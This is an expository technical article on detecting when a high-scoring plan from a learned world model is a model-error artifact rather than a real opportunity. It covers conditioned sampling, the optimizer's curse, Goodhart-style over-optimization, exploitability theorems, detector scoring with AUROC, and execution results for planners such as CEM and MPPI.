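# Detecting when a sampled high-reward plan is a world-model artifact

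## What a sampled high-reward plan is, and three reasons it can look good

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state and reward from the current state and an action. An agent can plan by using the model to predict the results of different action sequences, then carrying out one with a high predicted reward. But every learned model has errors, and a search for high predicted rewards tends to find them. So some of the highest-scoring plans would work, while others score well only because the model is wrong about a step they depend on. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) have devised tests to tell them apart.

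"World model" also has looser meanings, and *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys uses that range from video generators to reasoning systems. According to the survey, the term in model-based reinforcement learning often means only a learned transition function and a reward predictor. The problem can arise even with a model in this narrow sense.

### An agent in two rooms

In a task called Wall, an agent starts in one of two rooms and has to reach a spot in the other through the only door between them. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, trained a world model for this task on recorded movements. A ready-made vision network turns each camera image into a latent state, a compressed internal description of the scene. A second network predicts the next latent state from recent latent states and actions. The goal is also an image, and the planner looks for actions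 whose final predicted latent state is as close as possible to the goal image's latent state. The distance between the two is a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

Such models go wrong at the wall. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows a plan that a similar model, JEPA-WM, predicts will end at the goal. In the simulator, the same actions never took the agent past the door. For DINO-WM on the Wall task, the paper traces the bad plans to a fault in the training data, where each unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimates by half how far an action moves the position. The planner then found overly large actions that exploit this error.

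A plan is a sequence of actions together with the states and rewards that the world model predicts for it. The actions are fixed in advance. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) distinguish a plan in this sense from a policy, which chooses each action based on the state the agent has reached. The predicted return of a plan is the total reward the model forecasts for it. The executed return is the total reward the agent obtains by carrying out the actions.

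### Sampling on condition of success

An agent could draw action sequences at random and look at the predictions, but most of them would wander about the first room. Conditioned sampling draws from the model's distribution of plans *given that* they succeed or earn a high reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the standard formula. He attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(reward). (For this to be a probability no reward may exceed zero, though he also shows how to do without the restriction.) Asking for plans in which every step is a "yes" gives

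$$p(\tau \mid \text{success}) \;\propto\; \Big[\,p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where τ is the plan, *s* and *a* are its states and actions, *r* is the reward and *T* the number of steps. The bracket is the probability that these states follow from these actions. The exponential multiplies that probability by a factor that grows steeply with total reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, the bracket is the same constant for every feasible plan and zero for the rest, so the feasible plan with the highest reward is also the most probable.

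Levine writes the formula with the true dynamics. An agent that has only a world model must use the learned dynamics in the bracket instead. The bracket then excludes steps that are impossible in the model, which may differ from the steps that are impossible in the actual rooms.

A made-up example shows how the two factors trade off. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and the episode ends after at most 20 steps. The route through the door takes 12 steps, for a return of −12. The wall also has a hatch, which cuts the trip to 5 steps but is open only one time in ten, and the model has this probability right. Elsewhere the wall is solid, but the model always predicts that the agent walks straight through it and reaches the goal in 5 steps. The door plan has weight e⁻¹², the plan with an open hatch 0.1 × e⁻⁵, and the plan through solid wall e⁻⁵. If the sampler starts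 without a preference among the three action sequences, about 91% of the plans it draws go through solid wall, 9% go through the open hatch, and fewer than one in a thousand use the door. Levine mentions dividing the rewards by a constant, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 reduces the ratio of solid-wall plans to door plans from about 1,100 to 1 to about 33 to 1.

The hatch shows a different effect of conditioning. Nine times in ten, the agent stands in front of a closed hatch until time runs out, so heading for the hatch has an average return of −18.5, well below that of the door. The sampler still favours the hatch because conditioning on success affects chance events as well as actions. In almost all the sampled plans that head for the hatch, it is open. Levine explains that, under stochastic dynamics, the conditioned distribution replaces the ordinary next-state probabilities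 with the probabilities *given success*. This amounts to assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics, and he warns that the resulting behaviour is risk-seeking. Nuijten and colleagues call this "optimistic inference".

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, isolates the cause in a one-step choice where an action pays 1 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The action's weight is e^0.5, or about 1.65, if one averages the reward and then exponentiates, but about 1.86 if one exponentiates each outcome and then averages. Conditioned sampling exponentiates first, so it gives a gamble more weight than a certain payment with the same average. To correct this, Tolpin weights whole policies by their expected return. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) argues more broadly that, when the dynamics are stochastic, planning does not correspond exactly to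 any of the usual kinds of probabilistic inference.

### Planners that select on predicted reward by other routes

Exact sampling from the formula is usually intractable, so working planners approximate it or reach high predicted reward some other way.

A return-conditioned generator learns from recorded episodes which actions went with which returns. Given a high target return at run time, it outputs the actions that tended to accompany that return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a small gambling game to show how this can fail. One action always pays 1, another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third is also a gamble. If the recordings contain all three actions equally often, two thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 come from the sure payment and one third from the −2.5 gamble. A generator with a target of 1 reproduces that mixture and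 earns −0.17 on average. No amount of further data helps, because conditioning on a return of 1 excludes the episodes in which the same gamble lost.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious this is. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the success criterion and the objective used to assess the agent. When the two agree, it finds that conditioning on success improves conservatively on the recorded behaviour, with excessive caution as the main risk.

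Diffusion planners generate a whole plan at once, starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) build on Levine's formula in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. A network trained on recorded trajectories supplies the first factor, and the gradient of a separate reward predictor pushes each stage towards higher return. They chose this design because powerful optimizers exploit learned models and often produce plans that resemble adversarial examples, inputs that an optimizer has tuned until a network gives the wrong answer.

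In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 6,000 diffusion models to compare designs. They report that a cruder method can beat guidance. It generates a batch of plans without regard to reward, scores each with a critic (a network that estimates return) and keeps the best. The batch may contain ordinary plans, but the method still selects for high predicted reward. In *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the critic estimates how desirable a plan is without checking whether the agent could get from one planned state to the next. They therefore treat feasibility as a separate signal from value.

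Zhou and colleagues plan in the two rooms with the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM samples action sequences from a broad distribution, and the world model predicts where each one leads. CEM then refits the distribution to the few best-scoring sequences, samples again, and repeats. The mean of the final distribution is the plan. Tian and colleagues run 30 rounds of 300 sequences each and keep the best 30 in each round, so the world model predicts 9,000 futures to produce one plan. If a few of the first 300 sequences happen to cross the solid stretch of wall, they will be among the 30 survivors, and many more sequences in the next round will head the same way. CEM doesn't use an exponential of reward, but it is closely related to conditioned sampling. *Variational Inference MPC using Normalizing Flows and Out-of-Distribution Projection* (2022) describes it as a form of importance sampling,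 which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. The paper also connects CEM to the inference view of control.

### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose the wall has a real gap behind a cupboard, and hardly anyone used it while the recordings were made. A plan through this gap is a *real opportunity*. When executed, it achieves its high return about as often as the model predicts. This is the kind of plan we search for, but it would also look odd because little in the training data resembles it.

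The plan through the hatch is a *lucky plan*. It scored well because the sampler drew a favourable chance event, and it would have scored well even with a perfect model.

The plan through solid wall is an *artifact*. Its high predicted return comes from a model error, and the agent does not get that return when it executes the plan. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial when the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. In their goal-reaching tasks, this is nearly the same as an artifact.

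### Replaying a plan to test for luck

Luck is the easiest of these to detect, because the test needs only the model. The test reruns the plan's actions through the same model from the same start, without conditioning on success and with fresh random draws at every step, then averages the returns over many repetitions. The average falls below the plan's original score if the plan was lucky, but stays high if the plan is an artifact.

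| Plan | Predicted return when sampled | Average return on replay in the model | Average executed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the door | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Through the hatch, open in the sample | −5 | −18.5 | −18.5 |
| Through a gap that exists | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Through a gap that exists only in the model | −5 | −5 | −20 |

The justification comes from Levine, who corrects risk-seeking by holding the dynamics fixed, so that inference can change the agent's actions but not the transition probabilities. Paster and colleagues prove a matching result for return-conditioned generators. With unlimited data, such a generator reliably reaches a target if and only if conditioning on the target doesn't change the probabilities of the states given the actions. A replay checks this condition for one plan at a time.

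One replay is not enough, because the hatch plan passes a single replay one time in ten. It passes three in a row only one time in a thousand. Tolpin treats the return of a single rollout as a noisy estimate for the same reason. When he compares several candidates, he uses the same random draws for all of them, so the hatch would be open for all or for none, and differences in score would reflect the decisions.

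The replay test can miss model errors. If the model had the hatch open nine times in ten, the plan would keep most of its score on replay but still be an artifact, because the probability itself is wrong. If the model instead gives a false one-in-a-hundred chance of passing through solid wall, a conditioned sampler still prefers that plan to the door by about 11 to 1. Replay correctly rejects the plan as luck but doesn't reveal the model error. Replay can also underrate agents that react to what they find. An agent that finds the hatch closed and turns back to the door may do quite well, but replaying a fixed sequence cannot show this. A poor replay therefore counts against the sequence, and much less against policies that begin with the same steps.

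It is less obvious what "the same model" should mean for a diffusion planner such as Diffuser (Janner et al.), which predicts all steps together. Holding the actions fixed and having the network fill in the states, much as it fills in a plan around a fixed start and goal, can still reproduce a lucky outcome. If people in the recordings kept walking forward only when the hatch was open, then a sequence that keeps walking forward is evidence of an open hatch, and the network will fill one in. A separate model that predicts one step at a time, without access to later actions, avoids this problem.

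When the model is deterministic, replaying a plan always returns the same prediction, so replay filters nothing out. A high score can't come from lucky draws, so it must come from an opportunity or an artifact. The table's entries for the two gaps are the same until the agent walks up to the wall.

### Detectors and how to score them

Separating the gaps requires a detector, which is any score or procedure for deciding whether a plan is an artifact. Many detectors try to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data or imperfect learning. More recordings near the wall would reduce this uncertainty, but the agent still couldn't use them to determine whether the hatch will be open today, because that is chance in the environment.

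A common estimate is ensemble disagreement, the spread between the predictions of several models trained separately on the same task. Tian and colleagues built an ensemble for Wall from the released DINO-WM predictor and four that they retrained. The models can differ where the training data provide little information, but they may well agree on an error if the data are consistently wrong.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how much a state, an action or a whole trajectory differs from the training data. A simple example is the distance from a predicted latent state to its nearest neighbour in the training data.

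To turn these scores into decisions, a detector flags every plan that scores above a threshold. A false alarm is a sound plan that the detector flags, such as the one through the real gap, and a miss is an artifact that it passes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random artifact as more suspicious than a random sound plan. For example, there are six ways to pair one of two artifacts with one of three sound plans. If the artifact scores higher in five of those pairs, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how common artifacts are among the plans under test, but the chance that an unflagged plan is sound depends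 heavily on how common they are.

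## How selection on predicted reward changes the odds that a plan is real

Replay removes the lucky plans, but an agent must still decide how much to trust the high-scoring plans that remain. This depends partly on what fraction of them are artifacts.

### One real plan for every four artifacts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent samples 10,000 plans without regard to reward. Ten of them reach the goal in both the model and the environment, 40 reach it only in the model, and the other 9,950 fail in both. The model is right about 99.6% of all the plans, but if the agent keeps only the 50 that the model predicts will succeed, just 10 of those (20%) reach the goal in the environment.

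Selection has raised the chance that a plan works here from 0.1% to 20%. It has also raised the share of plans affected by the model's errors from 0.4% to 80%.

Now add a detector that catches 80% of artifacts and passes 90% of real plans. It lets through 8 artifacts and 9 real plans, so about 53% of the survivors are real. The same sum in odds is

$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{artifact}} \;=\; \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{0.9}{0.2} \;=\; 1.125$$

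The second fraction, 4.5, is the detector's likelihood ratio, which means the detector is 4.5 times as likely to pass a real plan as an artifact. If the agent tries the surviving plans one after another, it needs about 1.9 attempts per success instead of 5, but the detector also rejects one real plan in ten.

On a harder task, a smaller share of the plans that pass the same detector are real. If only 1 plan in 10,000 is real and artifacts are as common as before, the odds start at 1 to 40, and only about 10% of the survivors are real. Even when the odds start at 1 to 4, the detector needs a likelihood ratio of 36 for 90% of the survivors to be real. If it passes 90% of real plans, it must therefore catch 97.5% of artifacts. A second test that makes different mistakes would multiply the odds again. These figures assume that the planner doesn't search against the detector, since a longer search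 also finds more artifacts that the detector misses.

### When the score is a number

A predicted return is usually a number rather than a yes or no. A simple model of this gives every plan a true value *V*, its average executed return compared with that of a typical plan. The world model adds an error *X*, and the agent sees only the score *U = V + X*. Let *V* have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *X* be independent of it and normal with mean 0 and variance *s*². Then

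$$E[V\mid U=u] \;=\; \frac{u}{1+s^2}$$

For a fixed score *u*, the probability density of a split into value *v* and error *u*−*v* is proportional to exp(−v²/2 − (u−v)²/2s²), a bell curve in *v* that peaks at u/(1+s²). Large values of either part are rare, so a high score most likely comes from some of each.

When *s* = 1, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 is error. When *s* = 2, the expected true value is only 0.8. About one plan in 27 scores at least 4 when *s* = 2, compared with one in 430 when *s* = 1, so an agent with a poor model will seem to find more excellent plans.

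If the errors have the same spread for every plan, a higher score still means a higher expected value, so the agent should pick the top plan but expect less reward than predicted. A lower-scoring plan can have the higher expected value when the spread differs between plans. For example, a plan that scores 4 with *s* = 2 is worth 0.8 on average, while a plan that scores 2 with *s* = 1 is worth 1. This is one reason to estimate uncertainty separately for each plan.

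### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, which compares the chosen plan with the truly best one. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, because the agent picks the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. So its estimate overshoots its true value by at least as much as the best plan's estimate does. The best plan's overshoot averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and the errors don't affect which plan is truly best. The chosen plan's overshoot must therefore average zero or more.

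The winning plan's predicted reward tends to exceed its true value by more when more plans compete. With three plans of equal true value and independent normal errors, the excess averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten plans it averages 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of around two for 30 plans. Tian and colleagues' planner predicts 9,000 futures for each decision, and the same calculation for 9,000 plans gives about 3.8. The growth is slow because extreme normal errors are rare.

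Real differences between the plans reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options with true values one error standard deviation apart, they originally gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, which their 2007 correction raises to 0.54. The correction did not change the agent's 73% chance of picking the truly best option.

Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the disappointment. An error that shifts every estimate equally doesn't change which plan ranks highest. Errors in a world model are often correlated. For example, all the plans through the same stretch of solid wall depend on the same false prediction. So 9,000 predicted futures contain far fewer than 9,000 independent errors, and 3.8 is probably too high for that planner. But an error that only some plans share can still lead the planner to choose badly, because it raises the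 estimate for every plan through the wall above the estimates for all the plans through the door.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that treats each score as a noisy measurement, combines it with a prior distribution of true values, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. In the normal example, this means dividing each score by 1 + *s*². Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these distributions. For a planner, the prior is the spread of true values among the plans it samples, and *s* is the size of the model's error on each plan. If the planner assumes *s* is 1 when it is really 2, it will estimate a true value of 2 for a plan that scores 4, when the correct estimate is 0.8.

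A decision analyst who doubts the option with the highest estimate could also get a second estimate with independent errors, which would be unbiased. Replaying a plan in a deterministic world model can't provide this because it gives the same prediction every time.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal example, raising the bar always raises the expected true value. This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies the case where they don't become rare quickly enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

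The full result is in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Again *U = V + X*, but the agent now keeps everything with a score of at least *t*, and *t* grows without limit. The theorem has four conditions:

- *V* and *X* are independent.
- *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential. For large *x*, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed *x* as a single error is. In other words, a huge total almost always comes from one huge error rather than two fairly large ones.
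- Large true values are rarer than large errors by a sufficient margin. For some *p* > 1, *t*ᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero.

Then the expected true value of the plans the agent keeps tends to the plain average of *V*. In the limit, selecting on the score is no better than picking plans at random.

The contrasting theorem also requires independence. If *V* has a finite mean but no upper limit, and P(X > t+1)/P(X > t) tends to zero, then the expected true value grows without bound. Normal errors satisfy the condition on this ratio.

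A constructed example shows how the two cases differ. In both columns, *V* is normal with variance 1 and the error has variance 3, but in the second column the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail probability falls only as the inverse cube of the distance.

| Keep plans that score at least | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
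|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 0.03 |

Mild selection works slightly better with the heavy-tailed error than with normal errors, because most heavy-tailed errors are small. Stricter selection makes the results worse when the error is heavy-tailed. A score of 10 is most likely a mixture of value and error when errors are normal, but with the heavy-tailed error it is far more likely to come from a single error of about 10, so it gives almost no information about the plan's true value.

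Kwa and colleagues show that keeping the sampler close to ordinary behaviour with a limit on KL divergence is not enough to prevent this when the score is heavy-tailed. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A sampler can behave normally except one time in a million, when it picks a plan whose score is too high by about a million. Its average score rises by about 1, but its distribution hardly changes. They prove the general result for deterministic environments where the return depends only on the final state.

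Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two language reward models, which rate text, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is little evidence about whether world models have heavy-tailed errors in their predicted dynamics. In the two rooms, returns lie between −20 and −1, so no error can exceed 19 and the limit theorem doesn't strictly apply. But the errors there have a similar shape, zero for most plans and 15 for those through the solid wall. Once the agent accepts only plans with the highest possible score, it can't be any stricter, and the outcome depends on the ratio of real plans to artifacts with that score, as in the base-rate calculation.

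Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay objects that a measure typically works in the ordinary cases people chose it for and fails elsewhere, so its errors are nothing like independent noise. World models fit this description well, since they are accurate near their training data and can be badly wrong far from it.

Kwa and colleagues give an example where light-tailed error doesn't help. Suppose the model scores very good and very bad plans perfectly, but adds normal noise with variance 4 to mediocre plans, those with *V* between −1 and 1. The scores are unbiased at every true value, yet among plans that score at least 4, mediocre plans outnumber excellent ones by nearly 600 to 1. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value approaches 0 according to the paper, though a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre band. Either way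 it stops growing, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent of *V*.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion. When the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. Given the example above, this can't mean that expected true value always keeps rising. The paper also gives an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error where over-optimization occurs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines the "weak" form as over-optimization that is useless for the true goal and the "strong" form as over-optimization that harms it. Selection with independent errors can be useless, but the average selected plan is no worse than a random one, whereas with dependent errors it can be worse even if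 the scores are unbiased.

### Rankings that the model reverses

Perhaps the agent could restrict itself to a set of plans that the model ranks reliably. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when such sets exist. It calls two transition models exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the models rank two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. If one model is the learned one and the other is the environment, the agent prefers the worse of the two policies.

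The main theorem applies to finite sets of states and actions, with discounted rewards that both models share. The set of policies must also contain an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Any two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in one model and lowers it in the other, taking a small step in each direction gives two policies that the models rank in opposite order. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two models must rank all policies the same way, even outside it. The agreement extends beyond the subset because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and such a function is determined everywhere by its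 values in a small region.

The theorem is somewhat weaker than the paper's title suggests. If two rankings differ, they either put some pair in opposite orders or treat a pair as tied in only one of them. The theorem rules out a model whose only errors involve ties, so a model that ranks policies incorrectly must reverse at least one pair. It doesn't imply that the reversal is large or that the planner will choose a bad policy. The result also applies to the set of policies within some margin of the best one, so considering only good policies doesn't prevent reversals. But any two policies in that set differ in value by at most the margin, so choosing the wrong one loses no more than that.

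The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of candidates, such as 300 fixed action sequences. The paper doesn't show that exploitation is inevitable there either, only that for some finite lists, no imperfect model ranks the candidates differently from the environment without reversing a pair. In its counterexample, one policy earns the reward at every step, another never earns it, and a third earns it in one of the two states. Every transition model ranks these three in the same order, so none can mislead the agent. Which finite lists are safe in general is still an open question.

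A graded version of the definition gives a positive result. Two models are ε-exploitable if they reverse a pair of policies by more than ε in both models. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities (in total variation distance) over all states and actions. No reversal of more than ε can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) for discount factor γ, is at most

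$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If δ = 0.01 and ε = 1 (the maximum reward for one step), the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps.

Because δ is a maximum, a model that is perfect everywhere except at one stretch of wall, where it confidently predicts the wrong next state, has δ = 1. The safe horizon then falls to 2 steps for the same ε, however rarely the agent goes near that wall. No tighter guarantee is possible in the worst case, but this one is often pessimistic. For one pair of models with δ = 0.64 and an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversal was 4.35, while the guaranteed upper limit was 8.52.

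So a safe set would need to leave out the plans that use the faulty step, which requires the agent to know which step is faulty.

### Two environments with the same training data

Two versions of the building could be identical except that one has a gap behind the cupboard and the other has solid wall there. Nobody went behind the cupboard while making the recordings, so the training data would be the same for both. If training also used the same random numbers, the learned model, the plan through the gap and its predicted return would be the same too, even though the plan is a real opportunity in the first building and an artifact in the second.

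Any test that uses only the model, its training data and the plan receives the same input in both buildings, so it passes the plan with the same probability in each, even if the test is randomized. If it passes the real plan with probability 0.9, it also passes the artifact with probability 0.9, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A larger ensemble or a more sophisticated score doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both buildings.

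*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses two environments to show that its formula is tight, and the same environments illustrate how much reward such an error can lose. In both, the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the first environment, one action keeps the agent there, and the other may send it to a trap, a state with no reward and no exit. In the second, the two actions swap roles. If the wrong action always sends the agent to the trap and the effective horizon is 10, the right action has a return of 10 and the wrong one has a return of 1. Recordings that include no move from the starting state fit both environments, so any rule that picks one action from those recordings alone loses 9 in one of the two.

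Tests that add no observations can still be useful if an assumption, such as smoothness, rules out one of the two environments or makes it unlikely. Suppose that shifting the agent's starting position by one unit changes the outcome of a step by at most 2 units, both in the environment and in the model. A planned step that starts 0.1 units from a recorded one, with the same action, can then have an error at most 0.4 units larger than the model's error on the recorded step. This justifies measuring the distance to the training data. But the assumption fails at the edge of a wall, where a tiny shift can decide whether the agent passes or stops.

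Assumptions about structure can support predictions further from the data than assumptions about smoothness can. If walls of the same colour are equally solid everywhere, a hundred recorded collisions elsewhere are evidence about the wall behind the cupboard. The laws of physics can rule out one object passing through another, even in a place the agent has never visited. Ensembles help only if their members disagree about whether the gap exists. If they shared a bias towards predicting that the agent keeps moving, they would all predict a gap whether or not there was one.

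Knowing how common each environment is can also help. If 98 buildings in 100 have solid wall in such places, a detector that rejects every plan through an unrecorded gap will be right 98% of the time, but it will also reject the plans through the two real gaps, which are the unexpected opportunities that made the search worthwhile.

### Tests in order of the information they add

| Test | Information beyond the world model and the plan | What must hold for it to expose an artifact |
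|---|---|---|
| Replay in the same model | None | Cannot expose a consistent model error; removes luck |
| Checking the plan against the model's other predictions | None, only more computation | The error produces a contradiction |
| Novelty score | The training data | Errors grow with distance from the data |
| Ensemble disagreement | The training data, learned again from other random starts | The models disagree where the first one is wrong |
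| Second simulator | The data or physics that its builders used | It does not share the first model's error |
| Inspection by a person or an automated judge | Background knowledge of how such environments work | The faulty step looks wrong to the judge |
| Real trial | New observations of the environment | Conditions in the trial match those in later use |

The rows are not ranked by accuracy. A novelty score can do better than a crude simulator, and a simulator trained on the same recordings may add little to an ensemble. The middle rows could also change places, since an expert who knows the building may have better information than any simulator of it. But only the last three methods can distinguish the two buildings, and the simulator and the judge can do so only if their information covers that stretch of wall. A trial doesn't have to include the whole plan, since the agent can walk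 behind the cupboard and try to go through.

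## Carrying plans out: how often the best-ranked plan fails

Artifacts are defined by what happens when a plan is run, so researchers check all the other tests by running plans. Computing an AUROC for ensemble disagreement, for example, requires plans that someone has already run and labelled. Running plans also shows how often a planner's search ends in a plan that fails.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

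An agent normally executes only the plan its planner returns at the end of the search. Tian and colleagues instead executed CEM's current plan after each of its 30 iterations, always from the original starting position. They did this for 148 problems in the Wall task and compared two costs for each plan. The predicted cost is the distance from the goal that the planner minimizes, and the true cost is the same distance measured from the image the simulator actually reaches.

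The share of problems solved peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. Extending the search to 60 iterations lowered it to 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so anyone looking only at the predictions would have thought the search was going well.

The adversarial rate measures these losses. It is the share of problems solved at some iteration that the planner's final plan fails. CEM solved 122 of the Wall problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the failing final plan with the earlier successful one, the final plan had the lower predicted cost.

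They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. LeWM and JEPA-WM, like DINO-WM, are released models that predict latent states. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) resembles CEM but updates its plan with a weighted average that gives better-scoring sequences more weight.

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
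|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
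| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven of the thirteen have a rate of 14% or more, and these seven include both planners and all three models. But DINO-WM with CEM loses half of its solved problems on Wall and none on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. A low rate on one task is therefore weak evidence of a low rate for the same model and planner on another.

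The adversarial rate leaves out problems that the planner never solves. Including the 26 such problems on Wall, the final plan failed on 90 of 148 problems, or 61%. The rate may also count some near misses, since a plan can end just inside the goal area at one iteration and just outside it at the next. Near misses could explain part of the 7% on TwoRoom, but they are a poor explanation for Wall, where the median true cost rises after iteration 11.

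Stopping the search early would recover only some of the losses. CEM solved 82% of the Wall problems in at least one iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 56%, because different problems were solved in different iterations. Tripling the number of candidates brought no significant gain. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall to 37%, but left it at 16% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside that range before the restriction, so most of the bad plans there combine actions within the range into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

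Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from the same iteration and compared their costs. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. In the normal model from the previous section, this share is 1/(1+*s*²), so the variance of the errors rose from about 0.2 to about 1.3 times the variance of the true values. One likely reason is that the planner had already discarded the obviously bad candidates. The rest were more alike in true cost, so the errors had more influence on which ones it kept.

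### What caused the failures on Wall

The Wall failures go back to the mismatch between images and stored positions in the training data. To test this explanation, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions that they had corrected with the simulator. The success rate of the final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Positions read from the images worked about as well, with a success rate of 0.85 and an adversarial rate of 3%. Extra training can't account for the change. On a set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning with the original labels reached only 0.42, compared with 0.84 with corrected labels. (A penalty on plans that disagree with their own predictions reached 0.76 on the full set without any correction to the labels.)

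Correcting one fault removed most of the artifacts, which is unusually good evidence of their cause. Validation can miss such a fault. The model's validation loss was normal, presumably because the held-out recordings had the same mismatch.

Even with sound data, a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better plans. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained models of several simulated bodies and found that mean squared error was a poor guide to planning performance. In a task where the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, the planner did well only with a coarse time step, even though the model's error was about ten times as large as with a finer one. The ball's exact path after a collision hardly matters in this task, as long as the model doesn't let the ball pass through the cup.

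### Predicted and obtained returns in other planners

Researchers found gaps between predicted and executed returns before latent world models became common. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the behavior of a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They then optimized the valve settings to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, and when they applied it, the reactor strayed far from the prediction and exceeded its 300 kPa pressure limit.

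They also planned for two simulated bodies. The first, a cart that balances a pole, has few possible movements. The model had learned it well, and the planner did not exploit the model. For the half-cheetah, a running robot with more joints to control, the predicted rewards were much higher than those the plan earned. The gap was largest when they optimized the actions with gradients. CEM was less efficient at finding the model's errors.

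As a control, Lutter and colleagues ran the same planner with the simulator itself as the model. The predicted reward rarely exceeded the obtained reward with the true dynamics but often did with learned models, so the planner alone was not responsible for the excess. Even with learned models, the most common gap between predicted and obtained reward was zero for most of the bodies. For the humanoid, however, the predicted reward was too high at nearly every time step, and the planner found plans in which the humanoid floated in mid-air.

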